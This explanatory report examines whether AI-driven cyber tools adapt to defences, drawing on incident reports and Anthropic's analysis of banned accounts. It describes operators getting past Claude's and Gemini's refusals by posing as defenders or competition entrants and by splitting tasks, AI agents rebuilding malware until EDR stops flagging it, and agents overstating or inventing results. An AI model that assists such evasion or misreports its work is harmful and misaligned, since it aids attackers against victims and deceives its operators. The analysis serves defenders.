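# AI cyber tools that adapt to defences, and trusted access programmes for defenders

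## How defences detect attacks, and what it means for a tool to adapt

For decades, security companies have learned to recognise malicious software, its authors have altered it, and the companies have had to learn again. For most of that time, people made the changes themselves or wrote fixed routines to make them. In the last few years, attackers have also used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to write and rewrite their tools. Some now run these models as agents, which take a series of actions with software tools to complete a task. Defenders use the same models to find flaws and investigate intrusions, and some AI developers give vetted security workers fuller access to them than the public gets.

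In August 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that it had caught a criminal using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) makes a strong claim about why defence is becoming harder: "these tools can adapt to defensive measures, like malware detection systems, in real time". The full document, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), is slightly bolder. It says that "AI-generated attacks" adapt, which sounds like a description of what is already happening rather than what a tool could do.

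To adapt to a defence, a tool needs some sign that the defence has reacted. Its next version must change because of that sign, rather than at random or on a schedule. That version must also get past the defence and still do its job. All of this must happen before the defenders shut the attacker out.

In the case Anthropic described, the criminal had Claude Code alter a known networking tool so that Windows Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows, would not recognise it. When the first attempts failed, Claude Code supplied other ways of disguising the program. Anthropic did not say how long each round of changes took, or whether Claude Code detected the failures itself or the criminal reported them. Whether "in real time" is a fair description depends on the defence, because defences differ a lot in how they work and how fast they react.

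### A malicious file on an office computer

Suppose an employee in an accounts department opens an email attachment that looks like an invoice but is really a program. The attacker wants the program to start a command tool that comes with Windows, download a second program from a server, and set that second program to run whenever the computer starts.

Security software can first detect an attack before the malicious program runs. It scans each file as somebody downloads or opens it, and compares the file with signatures, which are stored patterns that identify known malicious code. If one matches, the software quarantines the file and stops the attack. Checks of this kind take very little computing time. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, applied the same idea to logged events and reports that a set of 29 rules took about a microsecond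 per event. The rules examine each event alone, so they miss anything that is abnormal only in context.

Signatures also take time to produce and distribute. *FDM* (2026), a framework for designing malware detectors, describes the process. Analysts classify a sample, study it, write the signature, verify that it does not flag an innocent program, add it to the database and send the update to customers' computers. One vendor may have a signature several hours before another, according to the *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, published in 2013 by NIST, the US standards agency. If the invoice program is new, it gets through in the meantime. NIST already considered this a losing position, long before language models. Attackers could buy toolkits and send every victim a unique program, and NIST wrote that products relying largely on signatures "cannot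 keep up with them".

Once the invoice program runs, behavioural detection looks at what it does. Ordinary software also starts command tools, contacts servers and changes what loads at startup, but an invoice that does all three within a minute is odd. Microsoft's *Use behavioral blocking* describes a product in which software on the computer reports suspicious behaviour to a cloud service, along with the process tree (the record of which program started which). A machine-learning system there classifies the behaviour within milliseconds, and the computer blocks the program if the behaviour is judged malicious.

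Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software that runs on an endpoint (a laptop, desktop or server), watches what programs do, and can block or stop them. It collects signals over time, groups related alerts into an incident that staff can investigate, and can act well after malware has started running. Commercial products usually combine signatures, behavioural detection and EDR, so the three are hard to separate in practice.

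Behaviour is harder to change than code. An attacker can rewrite the invoice program in many ways, but every version still has to contact a server if the attacker wants to control it. However, behavioural rules can also flag honest software, because it does similar things. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) found this in a related problem, detecting unapproved AI agents on office computers. It tested two simple behavioural rules on harmless "behavioural twins", programs with the same pattern of connections and commands as an agent, and the rules flagged every one of them. If a vendor tightens its rules, customers get too many false alarms, but loosening them lets more attacks through. Much of evasion, which means getting malicious code or activity past security software, depends on the leeway vendors leave to avoid false alarms.

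Microsoft has published the timeline of a real incident that shows how fast such a defence can act. The incident, at a direct-selling company called QNET, was much like the invoice example. A user opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows utility to fetch a second stage. Two detection engines raised alerts at 09:23:20. Microsoft's system decided at 09:25:02 to isolate the computer from the network and finished doing so at 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the first alert, without human action. After that, the attacker's software could not fetch a new version or send back information about what had gone wrong. Microsoft chose the case to promote the feature, so 128 seconds is probably faster than average.

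### Self-changing malware, old and new

Malware that changes itself is much older than AI. Polymorphic malware carries a routine that scrambles its code differently each time it copies itself, so a signature for one copy may not match the next. The author writes this routine in advance, so it can only produce the kinds of variation the author thought of. Analysts who get hold of a sample can study the routine and sometimes use it to recognise every copy.

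Some newer tools request new code from a language model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described an experimental program, one version of which used Google's Gemini model to rewrite its entire source code every hour. A model can go beyond the transformations that a malware author lists in advance, by restructuring the program or rewriting it from scratch. But relying on a model adds weaknesses that a built-in routine doesn't have. The malware needs a connection to the model and a working account, the model's developer can cut off that account, and the new code may not run. Google disabled the assets behind the experimental program, which could not yet compromise a victim's computer.

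Malware can also have new code without behaving in a new way. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, started from 405 samples of AI-enabled malware and concluded that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes", so existing behavioural tools caught it. Palo Alto Networks sells such tools, but the reasoning looks right for malware in which a model only rewrites the code. It would not hold if the attacker's model learned which action set off the alarm and found another way to achieve the same result.

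### Open and closed loops

A tool can change without adapting to a defence, and engineering has two terms that capture the difference. In an open loop, like a heater on a timer, the tool changes itself without observing whether a defence reacted. In a closed loop, like a heater with a thermostat, the tool observes how a defence responded and changes its next attempt accordingly.

The hourly rewriting runs on a timer, whether or not any security product has noticed the malware. Google also found malware that Russian state hackers had used against Ukraine, which got its commands from a model and, in Google's words, "blindly executed" them. That is also an open loop. Smalley's news article, *New malware uses AI to adapt during attacks, report finds*, blurred this by covering both programs under that title, though Google had not shown that either one observed a defence. The confusion is understandable,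 because Google itself had written of a step towards "more autonomous and adaptive malware".

Closed loops do not require AI. In the oldest kind, a person at a keyboard sees a tool fail and tries another. Microsoft's description of behavioural blocking distinguishes malware that mutates from "human-operated attacks that adapt" to what the attackers find on a computer. Ordinary automation can do some of this adapting too. In 2026 the security company Sophos uncovered a malware-testing lab in which one component collected the results of each task, picked a follow-up from a set of predefined workflows and reassessed as more results came in. According to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026), the component resembled AI-driven automation but was not a reasoning language model. A model could add the ability to choose a sensible next step after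 a response that nobody planned for, which used to require a person.

How much a tool can learn in a closed loop depends on the feedback it gets. *BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents build programs and try them against working security products. Detailed feedback about what had happened on the test computer helped the agents revise a failed attempt, but a bare pass or fail did not. Attackers seldom get such detail from a real victim's computer. Often they learn only that a connection has dropped, which might mean that EDR blocked it or that the employee closed the laptop.

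Defenders also run closed loops. In what Microsoft calls feedback-loop blocking, a detection on one computer goes to several classifiers, and the result can protect other computers in the same organisation and in others. An attacker who experiments on a live target therefore risks giving the vendor the sample it needs to block the attack.

### Three timescales

People use "real time" for at least three situations, and they run on very different clocks.

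A program can change while it runs on the victim's computer. This is probably what most readers picture when they hear of adaptive malware, but it has the least evidence behind it, since Google's examples are open loops. EDR also often responds by killing the program, which then can't revise itself. To close the loop, some part of the malware would have to survive, detect that the program was killed, and still be able to reach a model.

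An agent can change course during an intrusion because the model runs outside the victim's network, sends commands into it, reads the results and picks the next step. If EDR kills one of its tools, the agent keeps running and can try another. Claude Code worked roughly this way for the criminal of August 2025. A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a Russian espionage group whose agents monitored whether security products had flagged its deployed malware. If one had, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected, then staged it for use. Anthropic concluded that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around traditional detections faster than defenders can develop and deploy them. Its account of the group does not include how long a single rebuild took.

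An attacker can also do the testing in a private lab before the attack begins. The lab that Sophos uncovered held virtual machines for testing malicious programs against different EDR products. According to GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the US Congress's audit office, the agents looked for new attack techniques in published security research, carried them out in the test environment and reported the results. Sophos (2026) estimated that the agents had turned "weeks of manual iteration into days of automated iteration". Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools* stressed that people remained involved.

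Single rounds in a lab can go much faster than that. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, many runs succeeded on the first submission to the protected computer and took about 7 to 15 minutes, while runs that needed a second submission mostly took between 10 and 30 minutes. Unlike on a live network, a lab's owner can reset the machine after every failure, and no defender is isolating computers. A lab is not perfectly private, though. Sophos found the one in its report because an unusual computer raised alerts about malicious files in a test folder.

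A tool adapts in "near real time" only if it changes course during an intrusion, in response to the defence's reaction and before the defenders contain the attack. A lab that produces a new version of its malware in ten minutes is quick, but nobody is defending against the malware during those ten minutes. The victim encounters only the finished version, as malware that its security software does not recognise. Rewriting malware on a timer is not adaptation either, even if it is fast, because the changes are not a response to the defence.

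The Russian group's system is harder to classify because it combines the kind of rebuilding done in a lab with a live operation. Whether it counts as adapting depends on how quickly the defence responds. Vendors can take hours to ship a signature, so a ten-minute rebuild would be much faster. But the QNET computer stayed on the network for less than a quarter of that rebuild time after the first alert. The August 2025 warning is therefore most plausible for signatures and least plausible for automatic responses to behaviour.

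### Dual use and trusted access

These skills are dual-use, meaning they are useful for both attack and defence. Suppose a software maker announces a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, and releases a repair. A hospital's security team installs the repair on its servers and wants to know whether it worked. Checking the version number is not enough, because the installation may have failed halfway or an old copy of the software may still be running. So the team writes an exploit, working code that makes use of the vulnerability, and runs it on a test copy of the server before and after the repair. If the repair worked, the exploit should succeed before it and fail after it. The team needs the first test because an exploit that never worked would fail on the repaired server even if the vulnerability were still there.

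A criminal who reads the same announcement wants the same exploit, to use on servers before their owners install the repair. Anthropic's 2026 account of misuse lists this race among the habits of opportunistic attackers. The criminal and the hospital could send an AI model identical requests. They differ in who they are and whether they have permission to access the server, but the request contains no reliable evidence of either.

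AI developers have mostly dealt with this by blocking requests. The model may decline a request, which is called a refusal, or a separate automated check, called a safeguard classifier, may block the request or the answer. Either can block the hospital as well as the criminal. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work", and many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI had tasks like the hospital's in mind. Its guidance for security workers, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, mentions defenders who need to "validate exploitability in a controlled environment".

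A trusted access programme gives vetted users more capable or less restricted AI models than the public gets. The developer relies on evidence about the user and their authority to do the work, as well as the wording of each request. Its usage policies and other safeguards still apply, as in OpenAI's Daybreak programme.

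## Incident reports of malware and intrusions that use AI to adapt

Nearly all public accounts of adaptive attacks come from AI developers and security companies, and each sees only part of an attack. A developer can read what an attacker asked its model to do, but can see little of the victim's network. A security company knows which programs its software blocked, but usually has to infer where the next attempt came from. The accounts therefore tend to give the least detail about how attackers adapt after a defence reacts, which is the step that matters most here.

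### PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL

In early June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found an experimental program that it calls PROMPTFLUX. It is a dropper, which installs other malware, and it opens a decoy installer to hide its activity. One version used Gemini to rewrite its own code every hour. Another periodically requested new code from Gemini for evading antivirus software and logged the responses.

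Google describes no step in which either version of PROMPTFLUX checked whether antivirus software had reacted. The malware only varied its own code, and even this feature was not fully active. In samples that Google examined, the author had disabled the function that replaced the old code with the new, and had limited how often the program could contact Gemini. Some file names resembled the lures that profit-seeking criminals use, but Google reported no victims.

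APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. Ukraine's national computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported it under the name LAMEHUG. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The program posed as an image generator. While the user answered its questions about the image, it prompted an open-weight model hosted on the AI platform Hugging Face for commands to gather information about the computer and for commands to copy the user's documents. It ran whatever commands the model returned and sent the results to the attackers.

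APT28 chose the tasks in advance, and the model wrote the commands to carry them out. A model can word the same command in several ways, so the commands might differ slightly between victims and evade a signature that matches one exact string. Google does not describe any way for the malware to tell the model that security software had blocked a command. Newer samples were more heavily disguised and contacted the attackers' server differently, so someone at APT28 was updating the malware, but Google did not say whether detections had prompted the changes.

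Another program on Google's list, FRUITSHELL, does target a defence, because it carries text meant to get it past security systems that use language models. Its author wrote that text in advance, so the program is also an open loop.

Google's later updates focus more on how attackers work than on malware with a model inside it. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described productivity gains in reconnaissance, malware development and deceiving victims. By May, it wrote of an "industrial-scale application" of generative models.

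### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

An agent receives the results of its commands, unlike the model behind PROMPTSTEAL. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an agent-run operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

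A person began each attack by entering a target. The group's software then divided the work into small jobs for separate Claude agents, which mapped the network, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote and tested exploits, and tried stolen passwords. The results shaped the next requests. Once inside a network, for example, the agents, without a person directing them, tested each stolen password on many systems and worked out which services it opened.

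In one example from Anthropic, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, the agents spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to keep.

Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It's unclear what this is a percentage of. Anthropic puts the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort", but in its two examples people account for only about 3 to 5 percent of the time, assuming the shorter reviews went with the shorter tasks. Neither figure measures how much control people had. They decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper, and which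 data to take, and the campaign would have stalled without their approval.

GTG-1002's AI agents used the results of their actions to decide what to do next, but the feedback Anthropic describes came from the network: which services existed, which exploits worked and which passwords were valid. Its report describes no case in which a victim's security software stopped an agent and the agent found another way. Such cases may have occurred, since Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude.

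The operators got Claude to take part by saying they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing. They also kept each job small enough to look innocent by itself. This worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection. Google had seen a similar trick from an attacker linked to China. After Gemini declined to help find flaws in a compromised system, the attacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, got useful answers, and opened many later requests the same way. In this case a person, rather than an AI tool, adapted to the defence, which was the model's refusal.

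Outside security researchers were sceptical of Anthropic's account when it appeared, partly because it contained no indicators of compromise, the server addresses and other traces that would let an organisation check whether the same attackers had been in its systems. Some also doubted that hackers could get so much unsupervised work out of a model that frustrated its ordinary users. Anthropic's own findings partly support that doubt. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. Some of the 80 to 90 percent was therefore wasted work. These objections cast more doubt on the percentage than on whether the campaign happened, because Anthropic had the attackers' requests to Claude. Its September 2026 report did include indicators for several groups.

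### The Sophos lab

The malware-testing lab that Sophos reported in June 2026 is much better evidence of a loop that includes a defence, because the attacker built the lab for that purpose. Sophos's *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes four virtual machines. One ran Sophos's EDR, another ran CrowdStrike's, and a third had no EDR. The fourth was a server from which the attacker could control malware on the others.

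The unprotected machine served as a control, which an attacker would not have on a real victim's network. A program that fails on every machine is probably broken, but if it runs on the unprotected machine and fails on the one with CrowdStrike, then CrowdStrike probably stopped it, and the attacker knows what to work on.

The attacker gave several AI agents different roles. One, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, handled the core work and set rules for the others. Another tested tools against the EDR products, and the rest did supporting jobs like setting up machines and writing documentation. The central program added layers of disguise to malware. The attacker used it to produce nearly 80 modules, trying more than 70 techniques.

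Most of the modules failed at first. After several rounds, the agents reported that almost all of them got past the EDR products. Sophos found that the lab's own records did not necessarily support this, and could not explain the mismatch. Sophos has a commercial reason to doubt that its product performed so badly, but GTG-1002's agents had also reported successes that weren't real. Without an independent test of the modules, the claimed success rate is very weak evidence that they can evade EDR products.

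People directed the work, and Sophos found that AI mostly coordinated tasks and supported experiments. It described the method for getting past EDR as a structured engineering cycle with human review, but did not say how often a person stepped in. Like GTG-1002, the attacker presented the project as security testing, probably to get around Claude's safeguards. The attacker described it as a framework for red teaming (authorised simulated attacks). Sophos linked the lab to known ransomware and data theft operations, but did not identify any victims of the modules built there.

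In September 2026 Anthropic described a similar operation. A Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates, used Claude to find several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major intrusion-detection product, and confirmed them in its own lab. Some of the research continued while the operators were away, so it seems to have needed less supervision than the lab Sophos found. The group targeted about fifty organisations, but Anthropic did not connect the vulnerabilities to any particular intrusion.

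### Attacks reported from July to December 2026

More reports of AI agents in live intrusions came out in the second half of 2026. Not all involved criminals or spies. In *‘Agents find a way’ as AI attacks evolve*, Moyo (2026) calls the agent behind the July break-in at Hugging Face a "rogue AI". Among deliberate attacks, the strongest candidate for a tool that reacted to a defence is a Russian espionage group's system, whose AI agents rebuilt malware after security products flagged it.

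Anthropic calls this group GTG-20006 and considers it consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group tied to the Russian state. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone companies. It copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Human operators chose the targets and otherwise mainly edited the written instructions that drove the automated work.

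Some of the group's malware was also designed to freeze security updates on the victim's computer, so that new signatures would never arrive. A group that can block these updates does not need to rebuild its malware quickly to evade signature detection. The freeze would be less effective against behavioural detection, which can catch a new program with its existing rules.

Anthropic doesn't explain how the agents learned that the malware had been detected. They might have received reports from victims' computers, or they might have scanned their own copies with security products, in which case the system was close to a private testing setup that also delivered malware. Anthropic does write that when security products flagged the group's malware in victims' on-premises networks, the group used Claude to identify, modify and redeploy the affected parts, which favours the first reading. But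 Anthropic's statement that the agents were "designed to continue iterating" until the malware went undetected describes a design, and Anthropic doesn't report how many rebuilds succeeded. Other coverage doesn't settle the matter. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* took the rebuilding claim from Anthropic's text. According to Anthropic, Microsoft had published its own account of the group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi, but those attacks concern how the malware reached victims.

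Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026) gives a more detailed timeline, from the victim's side, of a break-in at an American retailer in September 2026. The attackers had control of a web server and spent 22 September typing commands by hand. They made typing errors, and security software killed every malicious program they tried to run. They launched one blocked program five times in about 20 minutes without changing anything.

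The next day the attackers submitted around 50 long scripts in roughly two hours. The scripts contained no typing errors, their output was neatly labelled, and some had comments that read like a model's reasoning. According to one comment, earlier negative results had come through an unreliable connection, so the test needed repeating by another route. About ten minutes after first querying the retailer's network-monitoring software, the attackers had worked out how to use one of its components to run commands on a second server. Symantec said none of the techniques were new. But the attackers had found and applied a complicated workaround much faster than their work the day before would suggest.

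The gaps between scripts never fell below seven seconds, and pauses of two to eight minutes came before changes of strategy. From this, Symantec inferred with moderate confidence that a person was copying results into an AI tool and pasting its answers back. It had high confidence that the attackers used AI. The attackers stole login credentials, but Symantec saw no data theft or encryption.

This looks like a person and a model adapting together. Security software blocked one approach, and a different one got through before anybody shut the attackers out. However, the blocks may not have caused the switch to AI, because similar labelled scripts had appeared on three of the retailer's database servers on 18 September, four days before the failures on the web server. Symantec could not identify the model, and it is unclear whether the attackers told it that security software had stopped their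 programs. The change of approach also took a night, which is slow compared with a defence that can isolate a computer in two minutes.

In a ransomware case that Unit 42 published in the same month, the agents seem to have worked with less help, although a person set the objectives and made the important decisions. According to Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, the attacker's agents moved through a company's network in under ten hours, work that Unit 42 thought would take human teams about two weeks. They mapped internal services, searched the company's code for passwords, gained administrator control and stole keys to its cloud accounts. The attacker then used the company's own AI services to continue the attack, and had an agent write an 80-page audit of its security failings.

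Unit 42 wrote that the agents "monitored, evaluated, acted and re-planned in real time". This is the clearest statement of live adaptation in any of these reports, but Unit 42 gives no example of an agent changing course because a security product reacted. The only defence it names as having worked was a rule on the company's code repository that blocks unauthorised changes. The rule stopped the attacker's attempt to plant hidden access in the files that define the company's cloud systems. Unit 42 did not report what the agents tried next. A rule like this gives an agent less to experiment with than malware detection does, because it doesn't depend on judging whether something looks malicious.

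Other reports from the autumn show that AI agents were running real intrusions quickly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes attackers using agent frameworks originally meant for security testing to carry out highly automated break-ins. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which agents used standard tools across several kinds of system. In *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, Faisal (2026) reports more than ten such campaigns between July and September. In each one, the attackers planted a web shell, a small script that accepts remote commands, and then handed over to an agent.

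One of those agents ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, or one every ten or eleven seconds. The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a person was in control. The agent's pace is good evidence that software was choosing the commands, but it is no evidence that the software was adapting to a defence, because an agent moves just as fast, perhaps faster, through a network where nothing resists it.

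### The cases side by side

The table includes the August 2025 extortion case, in which Claude Code helped a criminal disguise a tool from Windows Defender.

| Case and source | What the model did | Response to a defence | Reported speed | Human role | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX (Google Threat Intelligence Group) | Rewrote the malware's code | None | Hourly, in one version | Fixed the requests in advance | No known victims |
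| PROMPTSTEAL (Google Threat Intelligence Group) | Wrote commands to collect data and documents | None | No repeat cycle described | Fixed the tasks in advance | Live use against Ukraine; victim count unknown |
| Extortion case, August 2025 (Anthropic) | Disguised a tool after failed attempts | Yes, perhaps relayed by the criminal | Unknown | Directed the attack | Data theft from at least 17 organisations |
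| GTG-1002 (Anthropic) | Carried out most steps of the intrusions | No example reported | Several operations a second at peak | Approved each escalation | A handful of successful intrusions |
| Malware-testing lab (Sophos) | Helped build and test malware | Yes, in the lab | Time per round unknown | Directed and reviewed the work | Links to ransomware; no victim identified |
| GTG-20006 (Anthropic) | Rebuilt malware that security products had flagged | Yes | Unknown | Chose targets and edited instructions | Espionage against more than 20 organisations |
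| US retailer (Symantec) | Wrote scripts after security software blocked earlier attempts | Probably, through a person | Overnight change, then seconds to minutes between scripts | Probably relayed text to and from the model | Stolen credentials; no data theft seen |
| Ransomware case (Unit 42) | Carried out the intrusion and re-planned as it went | Claimed, without a detailed example | Under ten hours for the whole attack | Set objectives and made major decisions | Administrator control and stolen cloud keys |

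None of these cases has all the evidence needed to show that a tool "adapts in real time". Where a tool clearly responded to a security product, either the timing is missing or a person or a lab was involved. For the fastest agents, no reaction to a defence is documented. The missing evidence could exist in private logs, and given the abilities of late-2026 agents, it would be surprising if none had ever worked around a block during an attack. But no public report yet follows one attempt from the alert, through the agent's change of plan, to a second attempt that succeeded.

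### Frequency, failures and undetected attacks

Companies choose which cases to publish and tend to choose striking ones. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse". Andy Piazza, who directs threat intelligence at Unit 42, has argued that media coverage makes AI-enabled campaigns look more common than they are. A larger collection, such as the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over a year, is a better basis for counting than a handful of case studies.

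Even where a company gives a number, it's difficult to turn it into a rate. Symantec had investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May 2026, most of them in September, but it did not compare that figure with the total number of attacks it investigated. "AI-assisted" is also a much wider category than "adaptive". Part of the rise may reflect analysts getting better at recognising AI-written commands by their labels and comments, though these are not always present. In the retailer's network, the comments vanished for several days and then returned in a different style.

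Published cases probably make adaptive tools look more reliable than they are, because ordinary victims rarely announce attacks that failed. If the retailer's attackers had given up after their programs failed on 22 September, there would have been little reason to publish anything. A few failures do become public. Piazza told IT Brew that one autonomous hacking campaign had obtained only "some basic data" from a couple of organisations. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. That case is public because Anthropic was watching the attempts on its own model.

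Undetected attacks bias the record the other way, and they matter more here than in most kinds of crime, because defenders are less likely to notice a tool that adapts well to detection. Unit 42's *Incident Response Report* (2026) acknowledges that much of attackers' AI use happens on their own infrastructure, "beyond our ability to directly observe". Sophos might never have learned of the lab it reported without the alerts from a test machine. Even when investigators obtain an attacker's files, the record can be incomplete. In the campaign that Piazza described, Unit 42 recovered ten entries from the attacker's use of Claude Code, all routine checks and setup. It also found signs that the attacker had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in folders for developing exploits, but the attacker had limited what the program stored, and the conversations were gone.

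## How often attackers use AI to evade defences or make live decisions

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) counted what attackers did with 832 Claude accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these attackers wanted help getting past defences. Far fewer used the model to move around inside a victim's network, where an attacker is most likely to need to adapt.

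### How Anthropic selected and coded the accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. From those it banned that year, Guru and colleagues kept the 832 with enough detail to show what the attacker had been doing. An account shut after one suspicious request would have left little to study, so the sample probably leans towards heavy users of Claude.

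For each account, the team summarised the activity, identified the techniques in the summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public database maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It sorts attackers' methods into tactics (goals, such as evading defences) and the techniques that serve them. This produced 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account. That is close to the median of 16 different techniques per account, so the study seems to count each technique roughly once per account, however much the attacker used it.

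| What attackers used Claude for | Accounts | Share of 832 |
|---|---|---|
| Any form of defence evasion | about 702 | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 560 | 67.3% |
| Disguising code or files | about 538 | 64.7% |
| Bypassing, disabling or tampering with security software | about 456 | 54.8% |
| Gaining higher privileges or causing damage | about 187 | 22.5% |
| Lateral movement | 54 | 6.5% |

Lateral movement means going from the first computer an attacker controls to others in the same network. It made up only 0.7 percent of all observations, or 8.7 percent when combined with three other tactics from the later stages of an attack.

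### Why most of the use was preparation

The 84.4 percent figure counts attackers who sought help with evasion, and some of that help will have been useless. An account still counts if Claude disguised a program and Windows Defender caught it immediately.

Most of this work also doesn't require a victim. An attacker can use AI to write and disguise a program weeks before choosing a target, and the model gets no feedback from defences unless someone tests the program against security software and reports the results. Live work is harder to reach because the attacker must first break in, then either connect the model to the victim's network or copy results back and forth by hand. Some of the 832 attackers probably never got that far, or lost their accounts first. A shortage of suitable tools doesn't explain the gap, because 80 percent of the attackers used Claude Code, which can run commands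 as well as write them.

Guru and colleagues take the small share of late-stage activity as a sign that attackers seldom used models for adaptive decisions inside a network. That is probably right for the period, but 6.5 percent is a poor estimate of how many did. ATT&CK's categories describe a technique's purpose, not when the attacker asked about it, so tampering with security software could mean writing a routine in advance or reacting to an alert on a victim's computer. An attacker's agent can also adapt on the first computer it reaches, without any lateral movement, and plenty of lateral movement involves no reaction to a defence.

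ATT&CK has no entry for real-time changes of plan, so the coders had no label for an agent that met a block and found another way. GTG-1002, the study's most extreme case, illustrates the problem. This espionage campaign, which Claude agents largely carried out, used 30 techniques, while several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk used more.

### The risk score and its rise

Anthropic rated GTG-1002 at 100, the maximum on a scale that Guru and colleagues devised for the study. Up to 35 points depend on the attacker, including how clear their intent was, how skilled they seemed and how they tried to avoid detection. Another 35 depend on how much the model could contribute to the harm and how the attacker accessed the model, with interfaces that allow automation scoring highest. The remaining 30 depend on actual or potential consequences.

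The score adds its three parts, whereas traditional risk formulas multiply them. Suppose somebody uses Claude to build working malware and nobody knows of a victim. Multiplying by an impact of zero would give a score of zero, even though Anthropic would want to look at the account. With addition, the account can still score up to 70. The drawback, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, is that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

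The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second. Almost all of the rise was a shift from low to medium risk, because very few accounts scored above medium. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) summarises an earlier version of the analysis, which covered 793 accounts over eleven months, and reports that fewer than 1 percent of them (at most seven) rated high or critical.

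The scores also need not have risen much. The typical account scored just below the threshold in one half of the year and just above it in the other, so many accounts must score close to the threshold, where a small change is enough to move them across it. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average increase of about 0.6 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) would be enough.

Part of that increase may be due to better detection and investigation by Anthropic rather than a change in attackers' behaviour. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists its sources of leads as detection tools, its enforcement team, outside partners and public information. If any of these got better at finding serious attackers, the sample would include more serious attackers even if attackers in general had not changed. Better investigation could also raise scores by finding more evidence of intent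 or harm for each account. Guru and colleagues accept that improved detection may have contributed, but do not estimate by how much.

Claude also improved during the year. Because the score includes the model's capacity to help, the same request from the same person could score higher in February 2026 than in April 2025. The higher score would reflect a real increase in danger, but it would not show whether attackers had become more ambitious.

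A shift towards Claude Code and Claude's grading of attackers' technical skill look like weaker explanations for the higher scores. Agentic tools earn more points, but accounts that used only chat, only agentic tools or only the programming interface had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. Removing Claude's skill grade barely changed the ranking of the accounts (the rank correlation was 0.96).

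The best evidence that attackers changed their behaviour is in the techniques they used, which the team coded separately from the risk score. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that, between the two halves of the year, the use of AI to find accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9 percent and automated data theft rose by 6.2 percent. Its use for phishing fell by 8.6 percent, and building malware and other tools fell by 12 percent. All four changes point towards more work inside networks, but they are modest next to the rise in the share of medium-risk accounts from 33 to 56 percent, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Attackers probably did use Claude more during intrusions in the second half of the year, but the rise in medium-risk accounts likely exaggerates how much their behaviour changed.

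The study also found that technical skill mattered less than security analysts might expect. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. When the skill grade was removed from the risk score, the correlation between skill and risk was only 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in risk. Analysts can no longer assume that an attacker who uses a wide range of techniques is part of a well-trained team.

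### The attackers Anthropic could not count

These figures describe people who used one company's models and got caught. It is unclear which way this biases the results. Automated checks may find requests to write or disguise malware especially easy to recognise, which would inflate the share of preparation. But an agent working inside a network generates a lot of activity, which might make live attackers easier to catch.

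Attackers can also divide their work between models. Someone might write malware with Claude and then run the intrusion with an open-weight model on their own hardware, where no developer can watch. Anthropic would record only the preparation. Attackers who used only open-weight models don't appear in Anthropic's data. One person can also open several accounts, so the number of accounts may differ from the number of attackers.

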